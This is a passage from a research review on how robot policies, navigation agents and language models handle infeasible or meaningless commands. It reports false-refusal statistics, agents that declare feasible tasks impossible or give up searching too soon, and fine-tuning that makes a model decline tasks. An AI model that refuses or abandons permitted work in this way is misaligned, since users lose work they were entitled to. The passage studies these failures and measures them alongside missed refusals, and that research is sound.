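A model that refused every command would score 50% on this measure, far above LLARVA's 19.3%. IVA scores 50% on the jar-closing task without ever closing the jar. Hsieh and colleagues' abstract in the ACL Anthology, the conference's online archive, gives gains of 58.89% and 27.89% instead. The paper's results table fits the larger pair.

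On ordinary tasks, IVA succeeded in 96 of 225 attempts and LLARVA in 87, a difference well within the margin of error. Success at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan rose from 60% with LLARVA to 88% with IVA, while success at putting money in a safe fell from 40% to 28%, and opening a drawer and turning a tap each fell from 40% to 32%. With only 25 attempts per task, any of these changes could be due to chance. The declines could also reflect false refusals. The researchers classified each reply as an acceptance or a refusal, so they could have counted the feasible commands that IVA questioned, but for those commands they published only success rates.

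IVA succeeded in 92% of attempts at sliding a block, so its false refusal rate on that task is at most 8%. Its success rates on most of the other tasks are too low to give a useful limit. The ordinary-task results also do not isolate the effect of training on false premises, because LLARVA was first trained on a large general collection of robot data, while IVA was trained in one stage.

As with RAMA, the wording of a command may be enough to reveal a false premise. The phrase "take the … off the grill" goes with the chicken in every true command, so any other noun signals a false premise, and the phrase itself reveals the right correction. A model could score well by learning one noun for each kind of sentence. The published method always changes the words and leaves the scene as it was. A useful test would remove the chicken and keep the original command, so that IVA would have to notice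 from the image that the chicken was missing.

### Refusing and replying have different costs

A mistaken objection does less harm if it ends in a question. Suppose 50 of 1,000 commands name an absent object, and two robots catch all 50 but also object to 5% of the feasible commands. Each robot makes about 48 mistaken objections. If the first robot simply refuses, about 48 feasible tasks remain undone unless the user tries again. The second robot asks about 48 unnecessary questions, which the user can settle with short answers.

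The question also helps with the 50 commands that really are infeasible. Someone who asks for the drawer on the grill probably wants something that is there, and if the robot guesses correctly what it is, they don't have to work out what went wrong. With RationalVLA, they would learn only that the robot could not do it.

Unlike a refusal, a suggestion can lead the robot to carry out a task that nobody wanted, if it proposes the wrong object and the user agrees without thinking. In the published training dialogue, the user accepts the suggestion, and there is no example of a user who rejects it or names a third object. Hsieh and colleagues also scored IVA on a single reply, so they have not tested whether people can complete a task through such an exchange. They acknowledge that the model does not handle longer dialogues.

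Asking users whether they meant a command does not protect against unsafe ones. If a user asks the robot to push a block into an electrical socket, the user's confirmation would not make the action safe. IVA's data include no unsafe commands, while RAMA includes 1,110. A household robot would probably need to ask a question when an object is missing and refuse when a request is dangerous.

### When the question gets no useful answer

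In *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark*, Pourasghari, Sadidpour and Roustaei (2026) found an example of a planner that asks questions but still ends up refusing a feasible command. Their data set contains 258 Persian commands for 230 photographs of homes and offices. Of these, 23 are ambiguous and 13 are infeasible, including one that is both. The planner has to list the steps or explain why the task is impossible.

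The researchers prompted existing models with similar examples from the data set instead of training a planner on them. They also added a separate step to resolve ambiguity, in which one model asks a question about the command and another plays the user, answering from the annotators' notes. If the notes don't cover the question, the simulated user replies that it doesn't know. After at most three rounds, the command goes to the planner, even if it is still unclear.

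Pourasghari and colleagues examined the 12 lowest-scoring plans that their best system produced for 99 test commands. In five cases, the simulated user could not answer the planner's question, and the planner guessed wrong among the possible objects. In two others, the planner declared a feasible command infeasible. In one of those two, it had run out of questions without learning which of two objects the user meant, and it refused instead of guessing.

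The researchers point out that a real user could have answered a question about their own request, so these failures are partly a product of the simulation. But real users sometimes walk away or give an unhelpful answer, and the planner would then face the same choice.

The planner also made the opposite error in three of the 12 cases, writing steps for an infeasible command, such as fitting a laptop into a bag that was too small. The test set has only five infeasible commands, so the system correctly refused at most two. It also made at least two false refusals, so no more than half of its refusals were correct. With so few cases, the true rates could be quite different.

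Besides dialogues in which the user confirms the suggested object, training data like IVA's could include failed clarifications, in which the user says no, doesn't know or never replies. The right target response would depend on the task. If two cups are equally suitable, the robot can choose one and say which, but it should wait if one of them might contain somebody's medicine.

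## GR00T: teaching a robot to hold still on meaningless input

A robot that takes spoken commands will sometimes receive input that contains no task, such as an empty string from a failed speech recogniser or a remark from a nearby conversation. In October 2026, Jang and colleagues at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute trained GR00T N1.7, a general robot policy from the chip company NVIDIA, to hold still on such input. After the training, the policy never completed a task on an empty or meaningless command, although in two of three training runs its arm often drifted by several centimetres. The training made no difference when a command named an absent object, and the arm still moved every time.

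### What counts as not starting

The study uses LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks in one kitchen, including opening a drawer, turning on the stove and putting a wine bottle on a rack. All ten tasks are possible from every starting state, so a policy cannot infer the requested task from the scene.

Jang and colleagues ran each policy from the same 200 starting states under each kind of command they tested on it. They also kept the random numbers the same, so only the command changed. Each episode lasted up to 300 steps, and the software checked after each step whether any of the ten tasks was complete.

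An episode is a "non-start" if the gripper touches nothing, the robot completes no task, and the arm stays within 5 cm of its starting position. An arm holding still moves a few millimetres at most, while one reaching for an object travels tens of centimetres.

Given an empty command, one GR00T policy completed one of the ten tasks in 63.0% of episodes. The usual success rate would leave out most of these completions because it counts only the task that the starting state was created for, which the policy completed in 6.5% of the same episodes.

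### Six policies that always move

The researchers first tested six policies that had no training in holding still. On an empty command, all six moved in every episode.

| Policy | Completed some task on an empty command | What it most often did |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.0% | put the bowl on the plate |
| GR00T, fine-tuned by the researchers | 63.0% | put the wine bottle on the rack |
| Evo-1 | 56.5% | put the bowl on the plate |
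| GR00T, NVIDIA's version | 43.5% | put the bowl on the cabinet |
| Fast-WAM | 30.5% | put the bowl on the plate |
| SmolVLA | 2.5% | touched the stove |

SmolVLA completed almost nothing, but it did not hold still either. The stove was the first thing it touched in 198 of 200 episodes.

The starting states were the same for all six, so these preferences must come from the policies and their training. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) had already found that π0.5 and another policy, OpenVLA-OFT, carry out one default task in this kitchen when the command is empty or gibberish. The paper did not measure how often the arm stayed still.

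The commands "do something" and "xxx" had much the same effect as an empty command, so a switch that blocks all motion when no command arrives would leave most of the problem unsolved. The switch can also fail on empty commands, because one version of GR00T replaces them with "Perform the task."

Jang and colleagues then gave the two GR00T policies six impossible commands, including "paint the cabinet red" and "eat the cream cheese". The arm moved in all 400 episodes. NVIDIA's version completed one of the kitchen's ordinary tasks in 73.0% of its episodes, and the researchers' version did so in 61.0%.

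When the researchers replaced the command with one for a different feasible task, the two policies performed the new task in 96.0% and 92.0% of episodes. The command determined which task the arm performed, but it did not affect whether the arm began. This finding comes from two policies with the same architecture.

Some of the six impossible commands are imperfect examples. "Wash the plate in the sink" refers to a sink that is not in the scene, and "throw the bowl at the wall" may be better described as unsafe than impossible. Holding still would have been a suitable response to all of them.

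### Holding still as a training target

Teaching a robot to stand still can be harmful. In *OpenVLA*, Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) removed the motionless steps from their demonstrations because their policy otherwise learned to freeze partway through a task. Those steps came with valid commands, whereas Jang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by pairing stillness only with text that names no task.

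They started from a GR00T model that NVIDIA had trained on LIBERO-10, a different set of tasks, and fine-tuned it on 200 demonstrations, 20 for each kitchen task. Each time a sample came up in training, there was a 15% chance that they replaced its command with an empty string, one of eight neutral sentences or a string of random letters. The target for these samples was zero arm motion, with the gripper kept as it was. On average, training minimises

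$$L(\theta)=0.85\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\theta(s,c,a)\big]+0.15\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\theta(s,n,a_{\text{hold}})\big]$$

Here $\ell_\theta$ is the policy's error on one sample, *s* is the scene, *c* the real command, *a* the demonstrated action, *n* a non-task input and $a_{\text{hold}}$ the instruction to stay still. Training ran for 5,000 steps of 32 samples each, so about 24,000 of the 160,000 samples had a replaced command.

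The researchers repeated this training three times with different random seeds. As a control, they trained one more policy from the same model, with the same demonstrations and settings but no replaced commands. The table above lists this control as the researchers' version of GR00T. Comparing the other policies with it lets the researchers attribute a large difference in behaviour to the replaced commands, although a single control run cannot show how much ordinary training varies. The published experiments on iMotion-LLM and RationalVLA lack such a control.

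| Training run | Non-starts on non-task inputs | Median of the arm's largest movement | Success on ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0% | not published | 92.5% |
| Seed 0 | 87.5–100% | 2.6–3.4 cm | 95.0% |
| Seed 1 | 1.0–57.0% | 4.8–8.1 cm | 91.5% |
| Seed 2 | 25.0–81.0% | 4.3–5.4 cm | 94.0% |

The ranges cover different kinds of non-task input, including six sentences not used in training, such as "the sky is blue". The movement figures exclude the few episodes in which the gripper touched something.

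On ordinary commands, the three retrained policies did about as well as the control. They failed 5.0%, 8.5% and 6.0% of the commands, so their false refusal rates can be no higher than that. The true rates are probably much lower, because the control failed 7.5% of the same commands without having learned to hold still.

### The same training, different amounts of drift

Seeds 1 and 2 had low non-start rates, but those policies did not go back to performing tasks. Across 1,800 episodes with an empty command, "do something" or "xxx", none of the three retrained policies completed a task, while the control completed one in 60.5–63.0% of its episodes. The retrained policies touched nothing in at least 98% of episodes.

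The arms drifted instead, because the policies output small motions where the target was zero, and these added up. An average of 0.17 mm per step in one direction is enough to move an arm 5 cm in 300 steps.

The 5 cm limit exaggerates the differences between the runs. With seed 2, the median movement was close to 5 cm, so a slightly higher or lower limit would change its non-start rate considerably. But the robot did drift, and that could matter if someone's hand were near the gripper.

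A controller that treated very small motions as zero might stop much of the drift, but it could also interfere with slow, precise work. Jang and colleagues did not test this.

The runs differed most on the input "do something". The arm stayed in place in 175 of 200 episodes with seed 0, but in only 2 with seed 1. This input is also the least clear-cut of the non-task inputs, since the speaker evidently wants something and the robot could ask what.

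With seed 0 alone, the method would have looked almost completely successful. The three runs show that the result is unreliable, but they are too few to estimate how often the training works. Many other experiments on refusal training don't report repeated runs. Liu and colleagues, who trained arms to hold still partway through a prohibited task, used a single seed. In their tests, the object in the gripper ended up an average of 3.1 cm from where it had been when the retrained policy took over, compared with 28.7 cm for the original policy. The 3.1 cm may include some of the same drift.

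### Commands that look like tasks

The researchers also gave the retrained policies six commands naming objects that were not in the kitchen, such as "open the refrigerator door" and "turn on the television". All three policies moved in every episode and completed one of the kitchen's ordinary tasks in 66–70% of them, compared with 63.5% for the control. Each command produced the same pattern of outcomes in the control and all three retrained policies, so the training seems not to have changed how the policies respond to these commands.

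This could happen because every well-formed command in the training data was paired with a motion, and the robot was trained to hold still only when the text did not describe a task. A policy could fit the data by checking whether the text resembled a task command. No sample contained a well-formed command that the scene made impossible, so the policy did not need to compare the command with the scene.

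One of the six commands was especially hard to refuse. "Put both the alphabet soup and the tomato sauce in the basket" comes from LIBERO-10, the task set NVIDIA used to train the starting model, so the policy had probably learned to carry it out in another scene. A household robot could face the same problem if someone in the kitchen asked for an object it had learned to handle in another room.

Refusal learned from meaningless text did not carry over to well-formed commands that were infeasible in the scene. Jang and colleagues did not train on infeasible commands, so their result does not show whether that would work. RationalVLA and IVA, which did learn from well-formed defective commands, give some reason to think it can.

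Holding still was probably not the obstacle as a training target, because Liu and colleagues used nearly the same target successfully with well-formed commands. However, their model had to recognise only one prohibited task, which is easier than checking whether whatever object a command names is present.

Jang and colleagues also describe a simple text filter that accepts a command only if it contains a manipulation verb and otherwise uses only words from the scene. The filter would reject all six absent-object commands, since each contains a word that does not belong to the scene, such as "refrigerator" or "television", so it would do better on this test than the retrained policies. However, its word list would need updating whenever someone added or removed an object, and it could reject valid commands that used an unfamiliar word.

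A follow-up could train the policy on the same commands in scenes with and without the named objects, then test it on objects left out of training.

### Telling the robot not to move

Retraining is expensive, so the researchers also tried two methods that don't change the policy. The simpler one adds "if no task is given do not move" before every command. The other, an action-difference gate, compares the policy's planned motion with the motion it would plan for an empty command. They tested both on the six original policies.

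| Policy | Success, no safeguard | Success with added sentence | Success with gate | Non-task inputs on which the gate held the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 96.0% | 73.5% | 66.0–100% |
| GR00T, researchers' version | 92.5% | 88.0% | 91.5% | 98.5–100% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 80.0% | 87.5% | 100% |
| GR00T, NVIDIA's version | 96.0% | 94.5% | 97.0% | 99.0–100% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 82.0% | 95.5% | 96.0–100% |
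| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 1.0% | 67.5% | 100% |

With the added sentence, none of the six policies held still in any episode. Three of them (NVIDIA's GR00T, Fast-WAM and Evo-1) completed more tasks on non-task inputs than they did without it. The sentence also cut SmolVLA's success on ordinary commands from 75.5% to 1.0%.

The extra words may do more harm than their meaning. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, added neutral words such as "perhaps" and "meanwhile" to the commands for the same ten kitchen tasks. Adding eight such words, as many as in Jang and colleagues' sentence, reduced SmolVLA's success rate from 77.6% to 2.4% and Evo-1's from 89.0% to 81.8%, but π0.5's only from 87.4% to 84.2%. The same policies had the largest drops in both experiments. The comparison is inexact because Ide and colleagues put the words after the command and used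 a different version of SmolVLA.

Robot policies also have trouble with negation. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on ordinary commands and then tested it on negated ones, such as a request for any food except the chips (*Tell Robot What Not to Do*). It succeeded in 2.60% of attempts. Further training on negated wording raised this to 88.45%, which suggests that training can fix the problem. The commands ruled out particular objects or places, though, and none was a request to stay still.

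Jang and colleagues tried only one wording, so a better one might exist. But when Hou and colleagues prompted policies to check a command first, success on valid tasks fell more than completion of tasks with false premises or contradictions. OpenVLA's success on valid tasks fell by 20.2 percentage points and its completion of invalid tasks by 5.4. For π0-FAST, the drops were 38.8 and 20.8 points. Planners built on general language models respond better to such prompts.

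### Checking whether the command changes the plan

A GR00T policy plans a short series of movements, called a chunk, each time it looks at the scene. At the start of an episode, the gate obtains one chunk for the given command and another for an empty command, using the same image and the same random numbers. It then measures the distance between them:

$$d=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sqrt{\sum_j\left(\frac{a_{t,j}(c)-a_{t,j}(\varnothing)}{\sigma_j}\right)^2}$$

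*H* is the number of steps in the chunk, and $a_{t,j}$ is part *j* of the movement at step *t*, such as motion to the left or right. Dividing by $\sigma_j$, the usual variation in that part, puts all the parts on the same scale. If *d* is above a threshold, the arm carries out the command. Otherwise the gate holds the arm still for the whole episode by sending an exact zero, so the arm does not drift as it did with the retrained policies.

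The researchers set the threshold separately for each policy. They gave the policy the same command ten times with different random numbers and measured how much its plans differed. They then set the threshold at the value that 95% of these differences fell below.

For the researchers' version of GR00T, the threshold was 1.179. The median distance was 0.227 for "do something" and 2.670 for an ordinary command. The gate held the arm on 199 of 200 "do something" episodes and wrongly held it on 3 of 200 ordinary commands. For all the policies except π0.5, the gate wrongly held the arm on 0–5% of ordinary commands. The 200 test states were also part of the data used to set the thresholds, so the results could be somewhat worse in new scenes.

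With π0.5, the gate wrongly held the arm still on 22.0% of ordinary commands and let through 34.0% of the "xxx" inputs. Most of the inputs it let through ended in a completed task. If one input in twenty named no task, with the three kinds tested equally common, about 17% of the gate's refusals would be correct with π0.5, compared with 78% with the researchers' GR00T.

The commands on which the robot wrongly held still mostly came from three tasks, including the one that π0.5 most often performs on an empty command. This happens because the gate treats a command as meaningless when the plan for it is nearly the same as the plan for an empty command, as it is when a user asks for what the policy would do anyway. iMotion-LLM has the opposite weakness, since it tends to refuse possible manoeuvres that the driver did not choose.

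The gate would probably work poorly where the scene suggests a single task. Xie and Alanwar found that OpenVLA-OFT ignores the command when the layout of the objects predicts the task. In such a scene, a valid command would hardly change the plan, so the gate would hold the arm still. The gate is also useful only at the start of an episode. By step 75, the researchers' GR00T produced such similar plans for different ordinary commands that 94.6% of the differences fell below the threshold.

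Jang and colleagues conclude that none of their methods kept the robot from starting on infeasible task commands, but they tested only the retrained policies on such commands, and only on ones involving absent objects. They tested the added sentence and the gate only on ordinary commands and non-task inputs. The gate cannot check whether a task is possible, so it would let an infeasible command through whenever the command changed the plan enough. For example, "Turn on the television" might send the arm towards the stove.

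## VLN-NF: navigation agents that must search before saying an object is absent

The robot arms in RationalVLA and IVA could see the whole work surface from the start, so one image could show that an object was missing. A robot sent to another room has to go there and look. Su and colleagues presented VLN-NF, which tests whether agents can do this, at the language-processing conference ACL in July 2026. Half of its commands name an object that is not in the room, and the agent must answer "found" or "not found". The best system reached the right room and gave the right answer in 41.4% of episodes. Once in the room, it was right about 66% of the time, while an agent that always gave the same answer would be right about half the time.

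### How much searching a refusal needs

A search for something that may not exist needs a rule for when to stop. *Universal Scheme for Optimal Search and Stop* (2014) divides such a search into a policy for choosing where to look, a stopping rule and a final decision, which can be that the target is missing.

Each failed look at a spot makes it less likely that the object is there. In the model from *Optimal Distributed Searching in the Plane with and without Uncertainty* (2014), one pass over the target's location detects it with probability *p*. After *m* failed passes over a spot, the weight on that spot is $(1-p)^m$ times its initial value.

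The same reasoning applies to a room. Let *h* be the probability, before the search, that the object is in the room. Let *C* be the share of the room the agent has viewed, and *d* the chance that it recognises the object when it comes into view. If the object could be anywhere in the room with equal probability, then after an unsuccessful search

$$P(\text{in the room}\mid\text{not seen})=\frac{h(1-Cd)}{h(1-Cd)+1-h}$$

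Su and colleagues cite a memory study in which people misplaced an item about once in seven recall trials. If commands to robots were wrong as often, *h* would be 6/7. The table compares this case with a test set in which half the commands are infeasible, assuming *d* is 0.9 and errors in a second sweep are independent of those in the first.

| Chance that the object is there after all | 70% of the room viewed | Whole room viewed once | Whole room viewed twice |
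|---|---|---|---|
| One command in seven is infeasible | 69% | 38% | 6% |
| Half of commands are infeasible | 27% | 9% | 1% |

An agent that has viewed 70% of the room without seeing the object has good reason to answer "not found" in the test, but the same answer would usually be wrong in a home. Training on equal numbers of feasible and infeasible commands could therefore teach an agent to give up too soon in real use.

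### One feasible and one infeasible command for each search

Su and colleagues started from REVERIE, a set of commands for 3D scans of real buildings. The agent moves between fixed viewpoints and sees a full panorama at each one. One REVERIE command sends it to the laundry room off the garage to turn off the exhaust fan. The infeasible version sends it to sit on the stool in the same room, which has no stool.

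GPT-3.5 wrote the infeasible versions. Its prompt listed the objects in the room and allowed it to change only the target object and the verb that went with it. GLIP, a vision model that detects named objects, then checked every panorama of the room. If it found the new object in any of them, the program rejected that object and tried another.

The visual check is important because lists of objects in building scans are often incomplete. In *StopWatch*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) audited a similar navigation benchmark and removed 23% of the episodes in one test set because an object was unlabeled or mislabeled.

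People also checked a random 5% of the VLN-NF pairs (about 166) and found errors in under 2%, or at most three pairs. They checked only that the object was absent, and nobody formally assessed the search paths that come with the commands.

The training set has 2,362 pairs from 55 buildings, and the main test has 718 pairs from ten other buildings. Su and colleagues kept only 45% of the REVERIE episodes. The discarded episodes included those in which their search procedure could not bring at least 85% of the room's listed objects into view, so the test leaves out some of the rooms where absence is hardest to establish.

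Both commands in a pair have the same building, starting point and target room, so an agent cannot learn to associate refusal with certain rooms or routes, but it could still associate refusal with certain words. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, found this problem in a set of 1,636 answerable and 1,636 unanswerable questions about indoor scenes. After fine-tuning, a vision-language model correctly decided whether to answer 86.5% of the time. It scored 85.9% with randomised images, as did a simple classifier that used only the words.

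People wrote those questions freely, and words such as "who" often revealed the label. VLN-NF's rewriting leaves fewer clues of that kind, but the names of the objects may be a clue in themselves. Su and colleagues compared how often each object occurs in VLN-NF and in REVERIE, and report a total variation distance of 0.163. This is the share of one distribution that would have to change to match the other. If *V* is the distance between the objects in feasible and infeasible commands, an agent that knew only the object's name could reach an accuracy of at most

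$$\frac{1+V}{2}$$

If the published figure describes only the infeasible commands, *V* is about 0.16 and the limit is 58%. If it describes both feasible and infeasible commands, *V* is about twice as large and the limit is 66%, which matches the best agent's decisions once it was in the room. These are rough estimates, and Su and colleagues don't report a text-only baseline, which would settle the question.

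### Why imitation leads to early refusals

The trained baseline is DUET, a navigation agent that Chen, Guhur and colleagues introduced in *Think Global, Act Local* (2022). DUET builds a map as it moves. At each step it scores the viewpoints it has seen but not visited, along with the option to stop. It first learns by copying recorded routes. It then trains by choosing its own moves, while a program with a full map of the building supplies the best next step towards the destination.

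Su and colleagues added "not found" to DUET's options and generated reference searches for it to imitate. If the command mentions a landmark, such as a chair beside the target, the reference search visits every viewpoint from which the original object was visible. Otherwise, it keeps moving to the neighbouring viewpoint that reveals the most new objects, until it has covered every object or has no unvisited neighbour left.

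A shortest route to a known place usually has one correct next step, but a search can reasonably proceed in many ways. The final view also doesn't show whether the search is complete, since a corner without a stool looks much the same whether it is the first one checked or the last. Su and colleagues argue that an agent trained to copy such searches will stop unreliably and often too soon.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each reference search consists of five decisions and ends with "not found". An agent that can't tell how far it has got will learn to give "not found" a probability of 20% at every step. The remaining 80% goes to moves. If five viewpoints are equally good places to look next, each gets 16%. An agent that takes its highest-scoring option will then answer "not found" immediately, although by its own estimate there is an 80% chance that it should keep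 looking. In general, with a probability *q* for "not found" and *k* equally good moves, this happens when

$$q>\frac{1-q}{k}$$

DUET's map records where it has been, which gives it some idea of its progress, so the effect is probably weaker in practice.

In object searches where the target always exists, imitation can cause the opposite error, in which the agent reaches the target but doesn't stop. Liu, Tian and colleagues found that one such agent came within 25 centimetres of its goal in 76% of episodes but succeeded in only 52%, mostly because it kept walking. Each demonstration contained only one stop, at the end. When the researchers told the agent at every step which objects were in view and how far away the goal was, it succeeded in 89% of episodes. A comparable signal for VLN-NF would be the share of the room's objects that the agent has seen so far, which a program could calculate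 from the existing labels.

Agents that did not learn by imitation also misjudge when to stop. Wu and colleagues gave a GPT-4o agent answerable and unanswerable questions that led to the same place. In 100 successful episodes, the unanswerable question shortened the agent's path in 40 and lengthened it in 44. In *RoboQuest* (2026), a test of robots that search for and inspect objects, models failed mainly because they explored incompletely, most often by stopping while parts of the scene were still uninspected.

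### Scoring the search as well as the answer

An agent that says "not found" at the door will be right about half the time in VLN-NF. To avoid rewarding this, Su and colleagues devised a score called REV-SPL, for "reach, explore, verify". For *N* episodes,

$$\text{REV-SPL}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S^r_i\,S^d_i\,C_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ell_i)}\,\min\left(1,\frac{p_i}{\ell_i}\right)$$

$S^r_i$ is 1 if the agent enters the right room and 0 otherwise. $S^d_i$ is 1 if the agent correctly answers "found" or "not found". $C_i$ is the share of the room's listed objects that came into view during the search. The last two factors compare the agent's search length, $p_i$, with the reference search length, $\ell_i$. The first lowers the score for searches that are too long, and the second for those that are too short.

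Suppose an agent enters the right room, sees 70% of its objects, gives the right answer and searches half as far as the reference. Its score is

$$1\times1\times0.7\times1\times0.5=0.35$$

An agent that searched twice as far as the reference, with the same coverage and answer, would also score 0.35.

The formula suits infeasible commands better than feasible ones. An agent that sees the exhaust fan from the doorway and stops there has done what the user wanted, but it scores zero because its search length is zero. Even an agent that follows the reference perfectly can score below 1, because a search around a landmark may not bring every object in the room into view.

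### Better at reaching the room than at deciding

Su and colleagues' own system, ROAM, uses two models. A version of DUET, trained only on routes to the room, finds the right room. A language model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, then directs the search using descriptions of each view and estimates of how much open floor lies in each direction. ROAM answers "found" if an object detector detects the target with sufficient confidence. Su and colleagues prompt the language model to answer "not found" only after exploring the whole room.

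The fourth column below is the third divided by the second.

| System | Reached the room | Reached it and answered correctly | Correct once in the room | Objects seen | REV-SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET with "not found" | 53.8% | 33.8% | 62.8% | 69.5% | 4.2% |
| NavGPT | 8.2% | 5.4% | 65.9% | 59.1% | 1.0% |
| MapGPT | 30.0% | 14.0% | 46.7% | 63.3% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with marked images | 39.4% | 22.0% | 55.8% | 80.9% | 1.5% |
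| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6% | 37.6% | 64.2% | 82.1% | 6.1% |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6% | 41.4% | 66.1% | 82.8% | 5.6% |

ROAM's best REV-SPL is 45% higher than DUET's, but its decisions are hardly better. Once in the room, DUET is right about 63% of the time, and the two versions of ROAM are right about 64% and 66% of the time. Each system reached roughly 800 to 900 rooms, so these differences could be due to chance. Always giving the same answer would score 50% if half of the rooms each system reached were paired with feasible commands. That is likely because each feasible command has an infeasible counterpart, though changing the object could also affect whether the agent finds the room.

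Most of ROAM's lead in correct episodes comes from finding the room more often. With GPT-3.5, ROAM leads DUET by 3.8 percentage points, and it would still lead by 3.0 if its decisions in the room were only as good as DUET's.

The low REV-SPL scores are mainly due to long searches. In episodes where DUET found the room and answered correctly, it averaged about 12% on REV-SPL. ROAM averaged 16% with GPT-3.5 and 14% with GPT-4o. These systems saw 70–83% of the objects, so incomplete coverage explains only a small part of the loss. The GPT-4o version made more correct decisions than the GPT-3.5 version but scored lower because it searched more than twice as far.

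DUET saw fewer objects than ROAM and did not search as far, which is consistent with the explanation that it refuses too early. However, the averages include feasible commands, for which stopping early can be right. Su and colleagues do not report how many of DUET's "not found" answers came too early.

Only DUET learned to refuse by training on infeasible commands. In the other systems, "not found" is an option in the language model's prompt. NavGPT, which had no navigation training, decided whether the object was absent about as well as DUET in the few rooms it reached. The experiment also has no version of DUET trained on a smaller share of infeasible commands, so it does not show whether an equal mix of feasible and infeasible commands makes DUET refuse too readily.

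### Where ROAM's false refusals come from

Su and colleagues examined the feasible commands to which ROAM with GPT-3.5 answered "not found", and sorted these errors by cause.

| Cause of the false "not found" | Share |
|---|---|
| Never reached the room | 55.7% |
| Failed to recognise or locate the object | 31.0% |
| Poor control of the search | 13.3% |

The largest category is puzzling, because ROAM's search begins only when its navigator enters the target room. Either the agent mistook another room for the target, or the scoring counted a run that never arrived as "not found". The paper doesn't explain which. Either way, the user would hear that the object was missing from a room the agent had not searched. A separate answer for "I could not reach the room" would help in the second case but not in the first, because the agent would not detect that it was in the wrong room.

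Among false refusals that did not involve the wrong room, 70% were failures of perception. More searching would fix some of these by giving the detector more chances to detect the object, but it would also create more chances for false alarms. ROAM answers "found" as soon as the detector's confidence reaches 0.75 in any view. If the detector had a 3% chance of a false alarm in each view and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 26% after ten views and 46% after twenty.

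The test probably understates this risk because the data pipeline discarded every infeasible command for which GLIP detected the absent object. Such objects are likely to cause false detections in ROAM's detector too.

A second check could reduce false alarms. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (Paul, Butani and Martinson, 2026) studied robots that look for objects in images they have already collected. Existing systems that searched by text or visual similarity reported at most 9% of absent objects as absent. Finding candidates through image captions and then checking them visually was at least as reliable as an exhaustive search, with about a tenth as many calls to the detector.

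### The false refusal rate

Neither the VLN-NF paper nor its appendix reports the false refusal rate. The table of causes gives only shares of an unknown total. The decision scores do limit the possibilities for episodes in which the agent reached the room. If *F* is the false refusal rate, *M* the missed refusal rate and *A* the share of correct decisions, and half the commands are feasible, then

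$$F+M=2(1-A)$$

The two error rates add up to about 72% for ROAM with GPT-3.5, 68% with GPT-4o and 74% for DUET. If the two rates were equal for ROAM with GPT-3.5, each would be about 36%. Only about 9% of its "not found" answers would then be correct in a home where 5% of commands named an absent object, and 23% in a home where one command in seven did.

Su and colleagues also ran ROAM with GPT-3.5 on the original REVERIE test, where every command is feasible. It succeeded in 45.2% of episodes, so if it could still answer "not found", its false refusal rate was at most 54.8%. Chen, Guhur and colleagues reported 47.0% success for the original DUET, which cannot give that answer. ROAM's separate search stage brought no clear gain on ordinary commands, and its routes were less efficient.

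Anyone with the records of individual episodes could calculate the missing rate, but Su and colleagues' project page does not yet link to the code or data. Newer agents may be better at finding the room. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) reports that agents with no navigation training now rival large policies trained to navigate. Reaching the room more often would prevent some false refusals, but the agent would still have to recognise the object and decide when it had searched enough.

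## The Infeasible Benchmark: language models fine-tuned to decline tasks beyond their abilities

A robot may fail to refuse a command because it missed an object or its arm drifted. A text-only language model has no camera or motors, so researchers can test the effect of refusal training without those complications. They can also compare the model's answers to feasible requests to see whether learning to refuse made it less helpful. The test is easier in one respect, because a text model can never do a task such as changing a tyre and so doesn't have to compare the command with a scene.

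In *Recognizing Limits*, Zhang, Xu and Cai (2025) fine-tuned two small language models to decline tasks beyond their abilities. Their best method raised the larger model's refusal rate from 13.0% to 73.5% on one set of infeasible tasks, but only from 18.7% to 32.1% on another. The model's answers to ordinary requests also got worse.

### Four kinds of infeasible task

The researchers' own test set, the Infeasible Benchmark, covers four categories.

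| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Physical interaction | "Change my car tire on the side of the road" |
| Virtual interaction | "Which nearby stores should I go to get a hammer" |
| Self-awareness | "Sketch a scenario that challenged your worldview" |
| Non-text input or output | "Translate spoken language in a video into another language" |

GPT-4 wrote the infeasible tasks from a definition of each category and a few handmade examples, and wrote the feasible tasks in a similar way. A program removed near-duplicates, and two people independently reviewed each remaining task. The feasible tasks tended to be longer, so the researchers matched the two groups by length. The final set has 1,850 feasible and 1,898 infeasible tasks.

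These labels apply only to a model without tools, since a model with web search could find a shop that sells hammers. The self-awareness labels are more debatable. The researchers hold that a text model has no worldview to challenge, but it can write a fictional scenario in which its worldview is challenged, and that may be all the user wanted.

### Recognising an infeasible task without refusing it

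Before training anything, Zhang and colleagues asked existing models to estimate the probability that a language model could carry out each task. They told the models in the prompt that language models are not people, cannot handle non-text input and have no access to outside resources. GPT-4's estimates separated feasible from infeasible tasks with an AUROC of 0.965, where 1 is perfect. But GPT-4 had also written those tasks, and its AUROC was 0.847 on 400 tasks written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

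Without the explanation, models mostly attempted the infeasible tasks. GPT-4o refused 19.0% of them and GPT-3.5 refused 35.9%. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* suggests a reason for such low rates. In models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, internal activity differed between impossible and answerable maths and coding questions, but this signal was poorly aligned with the pathways that produce safety refusals. If the same is true of infeasible tasks, fine-tuning may only need to link this existing signal to refusal.

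GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are now old, but newer models have not clearly solved the related problem of unanswerable questions. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that abstention did not improve with model size and got worse with reasoning training. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about recent additions to Minecraft. How often a model responded that it lacked the answer was not significantly associated with its size or release date.

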